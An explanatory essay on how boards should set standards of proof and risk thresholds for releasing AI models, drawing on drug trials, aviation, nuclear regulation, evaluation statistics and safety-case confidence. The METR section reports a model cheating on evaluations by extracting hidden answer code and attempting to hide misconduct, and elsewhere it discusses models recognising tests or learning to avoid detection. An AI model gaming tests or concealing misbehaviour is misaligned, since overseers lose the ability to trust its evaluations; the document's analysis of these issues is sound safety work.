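American drug trials usually limit the false-positive rate, the chance that a drug that does not work will pass, to 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this limit would be if regulators tried to minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. By that standard, the usual limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, and too lax for prostate cancer, where it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

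Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different results. They assumed that a candidate drug was as likely to work as not. They used national data on death and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, and scored the side effects of treatment at 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71. Prostate cancer scored only 0.05, which they attribute to existing treatments. They then found the trial size and pass mark that would minimise expected harm for each of 25 diseases. The best false-positive limit was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease and 1.3% for diabetes.

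The same severity scores also give a threshold for the probability that a drug works, which is different from a false-positive rate. If L is the harm of side effects and B is the severity of the disease, the threshold is L/(L + B). For pancreatic cancer, this is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9%, so a drug would be worth approving even if it probably did not work, because the side effects are so much less harmful than the disease. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 58%.

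The analysis is crude in places, particularly in assuming that every drug has equally harmful side effects. It also applies only partly to AI, because drug trials have a known false-positive rate, while nobody knows how often an unsafe model would pass a developer's tests. But the reason for varying the standard applies equally well to AI. If two systems could do the same damage, a board should accept weaker evidence for one that helps doctors find a disease they would otherwise miss than for one that writes advertising slogans.

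Regulators have been slow to adopt this approach. The FDA has drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, as the main basis for judging a drug. But the first method it proposes for designing these trials still calibrates them to the false-positive rate, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

### Waiting and limited release

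Boards can also wait or release a system to a few people, and either may be better than a simple yes or no. Suppose the directors are 99.5% sure that Model M is safe, so that releasing it now would gain 0.5B on average. After three more months of testing they would know for certain, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. Waiting would therefore gain 0.9B if the model is safe and lose nothing if it is not, an average of just under 0.9B. The directors should wait, even though they have already passed the 99% threshold. If they could learn nothing from the extra tests, waiting would reduce the average gain from 0.5B to 0.4B.

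Economists call the ability to postpone a costly commitment a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on the established finding that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected gain before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns. It compares deploying a system immediately, waiting, and running a pilot, and treats a pilot as valuable only if it improves the firm's position when it makes the later decision. The study is about a company's own costs rather than public safety, but a limited release has to meet a similar condition. The board will learn nothing from the release unless someone examines what the first users did with the model.

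A limited release also changes the possible benefit and loss. Suppose giving Model M to twenty vetted laboratories would bring a fifth of the full benefit if it were safe, and cause a loss equal to B if it were not. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. Directors who are 95% sure that the model is safe should then refuse a general release but approve the limited one.

Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo, so the order in which people get access matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the effect of giving selected defenders access to a model before its weights become public. The chance that a defender finishes installing the model during this head start is 1 − e^(−μτ), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the head start. If defenders take six months on average, a three-month head start gives each a 39% chance of finishing in time,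 and a year gives 86%. Each extra month helps fewer defenders than the last, while everyone else keeps waiting. The paper also accounts for attackers and defenders getting similar capabilities elsewhere, which makes withholding the weights less effective.

### Losses that averages hide

An average is a poor guide when a loss is irreversible. If a company releases 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, it has a 63% chance of releasing at least one unsafe model. If the damage can be repaired, the benefits of the other models may outweigh it. But a large enough disaster might prevent all later benefits, so L has to include those lost benefits as well as the immediate damage.

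The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose an unsafe release would cost society 99B, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying 4B. If the developer received the whole benefit, it would need to be only 80% sure the system was safe for release to serve its own interests, whereas society would want it to be 99% sure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and found a similar gap. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for addressing the risks. A board that counted everyone's losses would avoid the developer's bias, but a favourable total would not by itself justify imposing a risk on people who gain nothing and have not agreed to it.

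Sometimes nobody can estimate L. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many risks of advanced AI, so they cannot list the possible disasters, let alone assign probabilities to them. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and another, working independently like insurance underwriters, estimate their likelihood and cost. This would reveal more dangers, though the paper accepts that the method can't remove the underlying ambiguity.

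*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes another technique, robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, rather than picking the best option for one forecast. The technique's value for advanced AI is still largely untested. Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions in which many harms are hard to quantify.

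A board that cannot estimate how large the loss would be relative to the benefit can work backwards from its confidence that the model is safe. Directors who are 97% sure should release the model only if the loss would be less than about 32 times the benefit, since 0.97/0.03 is about 32. If they agree that the true ratio is well above 32, they can refuse without knowing whether it is 500 or 50,000. The method fails if their estimates fall on both sides of 32.

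### How other industries set risk thresholds

The ratio L/(L + B) gives a standard of proof, but a board also needs a risk threshold, the limit on harm that defines "safe". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) translates aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour into one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying. It stresses that the Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies also commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food and pharmaceutical industries.

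British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, as Ziosi and colleagues report. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Since 1949, English courts have interpreted this to mean that a company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a £50,000 measure that prevented £20,000 worth of harm, but a British operator might still have to adopt it. The duty can require improvements even when nobody can calculate the total risk exactly.

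A limit also has to specify whether it covers individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of death, or societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of acceptable risk. Suppose unconnected accidents kill an average of one resident a year in a city of a million people, while a second city of the same size has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills everyone. Each resident faces the same individual risk in both cities, but only the second could lose its whole population at once. A limit on individual risk alone would not distinguish between the two cities, so it is a poor guide to the disasters that people fear from AI.

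Aviation's limit on failures per flight hour is difficult to copy for AI because AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. A limit per conversation would allow more harm as a model became more popular, and a limit per model would let a company double its total risk by releasing two. Much of the danger also comes from people who deliberately look for weaknesses and change their methods if the first ones fail, so past failure rates are a less reliable guide to future failures than they are for a turbine blade.

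### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

This difficulty is one reason Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds rather than to decide releases directly. They also argue that companies already make implicit choices about acceptable risk when they set capability thresholds. Stating the risk threshold opens those choices to criticism.

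A company could use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. In an invented example, a company decides that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a major cyber-attack by more than one percentage point. Its analysts estimate that 100 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. The existing risk is therefore about 1% a year, so the model may at most double each group's chance. The company's evaluators look for the test performance at which the model would do that, and the company sets its capability threshold somewhat lower in case the tests miss something. If there turn out to be 1,000 groups, the existing risk is about ten times higher, and the model can raise each group's chance by only about a tenth before the company reaches its limit. The company should then lower its capability threshold, even though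 the model's test scores have not changed.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends a more elaborate version, a Bayesian network, in which analysts link probabilities for a model's abilities, its surroundings and the resulting damage. Such a network can help a company calculate a risk, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is tolerable, and the paper notes that there are still no widely agreed criteria for this.

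Most companies have adopted only the capability half of the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no developer defined its tolerance for risk by combining the severity of harm with its probability. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' criteria are hard for outsiders to compare, even when they cover the same dangers. Some developers stop a release when a model crosses a capability threshold, whereas others strengthen safeguards and proceed. Developers also often leave no safety margin for tests that understate a model's abilities or for safeguards that fail.

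Developers are also inconsistent in what they compare a model with. Many judge only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline might be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline is the previous model and each new model is 10% riskier than the last, the tenth new model will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though each passed a test that allowed a 10% increase. A fixed baseline would prevent this. Companies also tend to judge each danger separately and rarely explain how they would combine them, so a model could be just below the limits for biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control and still pass.

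### Do numbers give false precision?

A figure such as 1 in 100,000 looks like a measurement even when it is calculated from guesses. If an analyst multiplies five estimates that are each ten times too low, the result is 100,000 times too low. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of danger. A numerical limit also gives companies a target, and respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) pointed out that a developer might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below the limit.

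Vague words don't solve these problems. A company can understate a risk as easily with a word like "significant" as with a number, and the error is harder to catch. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defends numbers by arguing that predictions using words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong and so less useful for improving the analysis.

Decision-makers who refuse to state a threshold still apply one. If directors are 95% sure that a model is safe and vote to release it, they have treated the possible loss as less than 19 times the benefit, even if none of them has thought about the ratio. Montazerhodjat and Lo applied the same reasoning to the 2.5% limit in drug trials. They calculated that a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.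 Nobody had chosen the limit with such a disease in mind. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that it came from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

This is a good reply to people who would rather leave the threshold unstated, but it does not make risk estimates more reliable. A threshold expresses how much risk people will accept, so a board can state it exactly without measuring anything. An estimate is a claim about the world and should be only as precise as the evidence allows. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the analysts' honest range runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the estimate does not show whether the model is within the limit. A developer that bears the burden of proof would then have to gather better evidence or propose a release with less at stake.

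## What can model evaluations prove, and what can they not?

Much of the evidence for releasing a model comes from tests in which nothing bad happened, such as the 300 failed attempts to get dangerous help from Model M. How much weight the board should give these tests depends partly on the number of attempts, which is easy to account for, and partly on the quality of the test, which is much harder to account for.

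### What 300 clean attempts can show

If the attempts were independent (the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another) and each had the same chance, p, of succeeding, the chance that all 300 would fail would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is about 5% if p is 1%, and less if p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

By the rule of three, if n independent attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting long runs of keyhole operations without a death. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can be confident only that the true death rate is below about 3%.

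An upper bound of 1% on the success rate allows up to 10,000 successes if people make a million similar attempts after release. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million test attempts with no successes. Software could send that many requests, but someone would also have to judge whether each answer would have helped an attacker.

The bound is not an estimate of Model M's true rate, which could be zero. Thirty clean attempts would give a bound of 10% however safe the model was. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes how drug companies use the rule, warns that it can make side effects that nobody saw in a trial look more common than they are. The board should therefore read the 10,000 successes as a number the test failed to rule out, not as a forecast.

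Engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before it failed, and even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate.

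*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does similar calculations for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If there were some deaths and the company wanted to estimate a rate of this size to within 20%, it would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. But injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that those rates are acceptable. Boards can similarly use tests to learn a lot about a model's everyday mistakes, but very little about failures that happen once in ten million uses.

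A successful attempt is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If one of the 300 attempts had produced a workable plan for an attack, the board would know that Model M could provide one, but no number of failed attempts could prove that it couldn't.

The board should also check which version of the model the evaluators tested. If they broke the safeguards, the developer repaired them, and the evaluators then failed to break them in 300 attempts, the rule of three applies only to the attempts made after the repair. Software engineers have tried to get around this limit by modelling how much each repair improves a program. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six real programs and found that reaching their target reliability would still take at least tens of thousands of years of testing.

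### A failure rate is not the chance that a model is unsafe

The directors want to be more than 99% sure that Model M is safe. Evidence that dangerous requests probably succeed less than 1% of the time does not meet that standard, because it gives a success rate per attempt rather than the probability that the model is safe. The directors may confuse the two.

Suppose the directors initially think there is a 5% chance that Model M is unsafe. If an unsafe model would give dangerous help in one attempt out of 50, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 attempts without doing so. A clean record would then lower the directors' estimate to about 1 in 8,000. But if an unsafe model would give dangerous help only once in 10,000 attempts, it would get through the 300 attempts 97% of the time, and their estimate would fall only to 4.9%. At that rate, the model would still give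 dangerous help about 100 times in a million attempts, which could be far too many.

The board therefore can't interpret the result until it has decided how rarely a model could fail and still do unacceptable harm. It also needs a starting probability. The rule of three doesn't use one, so it is simple and hard to manipulate, but it ignores everything else people know about the model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 paper on events that have not yet happened, argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and using all the available information. A board that treated the 1% bound as Model M's true rate would have to treat every model with 300 clean attempts the same way, whatever else it knew about them.

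The drawback is that the answer then depends on what the directors believed before the test. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. For a car, this earlier confidence can come from the precautions its designers took. Most of an AI model's abilities emerge during training instead of being individually designed, so a board has less to base its starting probability on.

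### What a passed test is worth

Boards often hear only that a model passed a test. To see how much this proves, suppose that 5% of 10,000 models are unsafe, and that a test catches 80% of the unsafe models and passes 90% of the safe ones. Then 100 of the 500 unsafe models pass, along with 8,550 of the 9,500 safe ones. A model that has passed therefore has a 100 in 8,650 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.2%. This is much lower than the original 5%, but it means the model is about 98.8% likely to be safe, slightly below the board's standard of 99%.

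The result depends heavily on how many unsafe models the test catches. In each row below, the test still passes 90% of safe models.

| Unsafe models that the test catches | Unsafe models that pass, out of 500 | Chance that a model that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 40% | 300 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 450 | 5.0% |

The test in the last row provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, because safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass it. Yet the board would receive the same one-word result from all four tests.

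How much a pass proves also depends on how common unsafe models are. If 20% of models like Model M were unsafe, Model M would still have a 5.3% chance of being unsafe after passing the test that catches 80% of unsafe models.

Failing a test also doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. The test that catches 80% of unsafe models fails 400 of them, but it also fails 950 safe ones. A model that fails therefore has about a 70% chance of being safe, and its developer can truthfully say that it is probably safe. But a board that requires a 99% chance should still refuse to release the model while the developer finds out why it failed.

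To measure directly what share of unsafe models a test catches, researchers would need many models already known to be unsafe. They can train models to have hidden faults and count how many the testers find. This is useful, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

### Why a second test adds less than it seems to

Suppose the 8,650 models that passed take a second test that is as good as the first and independent of it. Then 7,695 safe models and only 20 unsafe ones would pass both, so the chance that a model that passes both is unsafe would fall to about 0.3%. A developer could apparently meet any standard of proof by running enough such tests.

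But the 100 unsafe models that passed the first test are the ones whose faults it misses, and a similar test will probably miss many of them again. If the second test catches only a quarter of them, the chance that a model that passes both tests is unsafe falls to just under 1%. The developer will also have wrongly failed another 855 safe models.

AI evaluators who have read the same papers and learned the same methods of attack probably share some blind spots. Software engineers found a similar problem when some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Two versions would rarely be wrong at once if the teams made unrelated mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far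 more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. The experiment was about programmers, so it only suggests what might happen with AI evaluators.

The same problem can arise within a single test. Suppose Model M's evaluators had only ten ideas and reworded each one 30 times, and every version of an idea would fail if the first one did. They would in effect have made ten attempts, and the upper bound would be about 26% instead of 1%. The board would learn more from a few attempts by a new expert, or in another language, than from 300 more rewordings.

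Attackers don't act independently either. Once one finds a method that works, others can copy it, and a method that took a million attempts to discover may then succeed nearly every time.

### Does the test measure what matters?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence about medical treatments, suggests two questions when a trial reports no harm. One is how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, which the rule of three can help with. The other is how thoroughly they looked for harm.

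Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They need the concept because nobody can directly observe a trait such as intelligence, and nobody can directly observe an AI model's abilities either. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often equate a high score on a mathematics benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with being good at mathematics. Yet changing the names in an arithmetic problem can sharply alter a model's score.

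Kearns suggests combining many benchmarks so that their errors average out. This works for unrelated errors, but if every benchmark consists of written questions, averaging them won't show whether a model can help someone in a laboratory. Kearns also found that when existing statistical methods used benchmark scores to estimate models' abilities, the estimates often reflected the models' size instead. In the thesis, Kearns proposes a method that separates ability from size and better predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation.

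Many benchmarks have weaknesses that a reader could spot. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers assessing the same benchmark agreed only moderately. They also cover only published academic research, and the tests that developers run privately could be better or worse.

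The missing uncertainty estimates matter because small differences in scores are often due to luck. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 88%, so a rival that answers 84 correctly may be no better. With 500 questions, the interval for a score of 80% would narrow to about 76% to 84%. But these intervals account only for luck in which questions the evaluators chose, not for the possibility that the questions were bad.

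Evaluation scores can be too high or too low, and which error matters more depends on the decision. A buyer choosing a programming assistant should worry most about inflated scores, which can result if the test questions and answers leaked into the model's training data. A board checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold should worry more about scores that are too low. This can happen if evaluators don't know how to get the best performance from the model, or don't give it the tools that a criminal would. The model might also recognise the test and behave differently.

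### Novices in a biology laboratory

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by having people attempt the actual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

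Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). These are too few successes to show that AI is useless to novices. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

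The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks, a calculation they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end of this range, AI would have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, and at the high end it would have more than doubled it. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

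An official reading this trial could conclude that AI models available in mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks, and could be fairly confident that the models did not triple the average novice's chance of success at a typical task. These findings are valuable because leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, and someone who had seen only those scores might have expected the novices to do much better. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

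The official could not conclude from the trial that AI gave no help, or that it would give little help to a trained biologist. The trial also does not cover the more capable models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, partly because many participants may not have known how to get the most from the models. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. An average can also hide the results of a few unusually able and determined people, who may pose the greatest danger. On the other hand, the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so the task may have been easier than it would be for a real attacker.

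### One model with three time horizons

A test can also give very different results depending on how evaluators score it. METR (2026), an organisation that independently evaluates advanced AI models, calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had previously tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

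METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given, and well beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A director who saw only the first row might think the true figure was almost certainly below 40 hours, although both other estimates are higher. The interval accounts for chance variation in the results but not for the choice of how to treat cheating, which matters more here.

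The best way to score cheating depends on why someone wants the score. A company buying a programming assistant should count cheating as failure, because it wants working software. A board worried that a model could break into computers should be more hesitant to count it as failure, because finding hidden information is part of what the board fears.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the level OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own results, and a trend is least useful for a model that departs from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and put the model below High, a lower threshold for the same risk. A minister could cite METR's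 evaluation as evidence that Sol is below Critical, but the three time horizons are too far apart to show that it is below either threshold.

Time horizons have been more useful for other models. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It considered this improvement in line with the existing trend and judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor.

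METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misconduct, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. METR might be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It had already observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. This argument is sound if nobody can tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has become better at hiding it, even though it means that good behaviour can count against a developer. METR says that telling real improvement from concealment would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

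A confidentiality agreement also limited METR's evaluation, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information.

### When the questions are wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well AI models program. It contains 500 problems based on faults that programmers had fixed in publicly available software. The model receives a description of the fault and has to repair the code so that it passes automated tests the model cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

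The review missed many serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the fault correctly and still fail.

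That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved by honest means, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. The small rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, may therefore have occurred because the models had few fair problems left to solve, rather than because AI was reaching its limits. The audit covered problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362.

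Leaked answers, by contrast, inflated scores. Every model OpenAI checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it had memorized the software's release notes, which described a feature the hidden tests required. Some scores were therefore too high and others too low for reasons unrelated to programming ability, and there is no simple way to correct for both.

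A buyer could still learn something from a very large gap between two models' scores, but a gap of two or three points near the top was not a good reason to choose one model over the other. Neither a buyer nor a board could conclude that a model with a score of 80% would complete 80% of a company's programming work.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. AI-assisted reviewers identified 200 broken tasks among the 731 they screened, while human engineers identified 249, so the two groups did not fully agree on what counted as broken.

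These mistakes were found in programming tests, where a reviewer can run the code to see whether it works. A biologist checking a question about a dangerous experiment can't safely run the experiment. Developers also have good reasons to keep such questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let the answers leak into training data. But a board that relies on a secret test depends on the developer, or on the few outsiders who have seen the questions, to find its mistakes.

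## How much confidence does a whole safety argument deserve?

Even a sound evaluation result supports only part of the argument for releasing a model. The developer also has to argue that the evaluators tested the right abilities, that the safeguards will keep working after release, and that staff will respond in time if something goes wrong. A board's small doubts about each of these points can add up to a good reason to doubt the conclusion.

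### How claims, evidence and reasons fit together

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out a framework, Assurance 2.0, for judging the safety cases of systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. In this framework, a safety case is a tree with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it that must together guarantee that the main claim is true, and evidence at the bottom. The developer must also justify each step, often with a side-claim that states a condition the step depends on.

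Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the framework to part of an imaginary safety case about cyber-attacks. The developer claims it could detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within five more, and the company will switch the system off within a day of learning that it is no longer safe. The total is seven days only if there are no delays between stages, so the developer must add a side-claim that there will be none. Each subclaim also has its own evidence and its own side-claim, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown was realistic. The argument therefore has seven components, three pieces of evidence and four side-claims.

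Evidence normally supports a claim in two steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as going from something measured to something useful. For Model M, the measured claim is that evaluators failed 300 times to get dangerous help, and the useful claim is that attackers would fail too. The board can be almost certain that the evaluators failed and still seriously doubt that attackers would.

### Confidence in an argument and probability in a claim

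A board's confidence in a claim is separate from any probability the claim contains. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier account of the framework, gives the example of being 95% confident that a system is more than 99.9% reliable.

A developer can often justify more confidence in a safety argument by making a weaker claim. For example, it will struggle to show that a model poses no risk of cyber-attacks, but it might make a stronger case that the yearly chance of an attack costing over a billion dollars is below some limit.

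To estimate the overall risk, a board has to consider what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula

R = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂

where c is the confidence in the argument, r₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and r₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose Model M's safety case puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million. The directors are 99% confident in the argument, and would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, 11 times the claimed figure. If the developer lowered its claim to one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 10 in a million. If it raised the board's confidence to 99.9% instead, the risk would fall to about 2 in a million.

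### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its components. One is to multiply the confidences together. The other is to add up the doubts (a component with 90% confidence has 10% doubt) and subtract the total from 100%. The table shows the results for an argument with seven components.

| Confidence in each component | Multiplying the confidences | Subtracting the summed doubts |
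|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

For their seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence and between 0.7 and 0.9 for the side-claims. Multiplying these gave an overall confidence of about 0.2. The doubts (one minus each confidence) added up to 1.5, and subtracting that from one gave −0.5, which they rounded up to 0. These results show how quickly moderate doubts accumulate, though they don't describe a real system.

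A complete safety case would have many more components. If it had 100, with 99.3% confidence in each, multiplying would give about 50% confidence in the whole case. The board of Model M wants to be more than 99% sure, which would require about 99.86% confidence in each component even if there were only seven. One component might be the claim that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day, and nobody can judge that accurately enough to tell 99.86% from 99%.

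### What the calculations assume

Multiplying is correct only if the components are independent. In the seven-day argument they probably aren't, because the same team and budget might cover detection, revision and shutdown. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that summing the doubts also works for correlated claims, where it gives the lowest possible confidence.

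If a safety argument needs all seven of its components to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It is 30% if no two components could fail together, and 48% if they are independent. It is 90% if they all depend on one thing, such as the competence of the security team, so that they hold or fail together. Shared causes therefore help this kind of argument, but they make a second safety test less useful, because a second test helps only if it catches faults that the first one missed.

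Both methods also treat every component as necessary, but the developer could miss one of its targets and still meet the seven-day limit. If detection took three days, revision two and shutdown one, the system would be offline in six days. The calculation still counts the slow detection as a failure of the whole argument, so it makes the overall confidence too low.

A more thorough safety case gets a lower score. Suppose one developer lists five components at 95% each, which multiply to 77%. A competitor with an identical system lists the same five plus two assumptions, also at 95%, and gets 70%. A board that compared the two scores would favour the first developer, even though it relies on the same two assumptions and, by leaving them out, has in effect treated them as certain.

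### Repairs, and the judgement they require

Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust a calculated figure by hand, for example to give credit for an argument that proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Assessors can use these adjustments to correct an absurd result, but also to reach whatever result the developer wants. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and suggest limiting them or requiring assessors to justify them.

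Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, although they still think multiplying confidences is right for the seven-day argument. Their new rules depend on why a claim has several subclaims. If two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, assessors should multiply the doubts instead. In their example, testing makes assessors 95% sure that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90% sure. The doubts are 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

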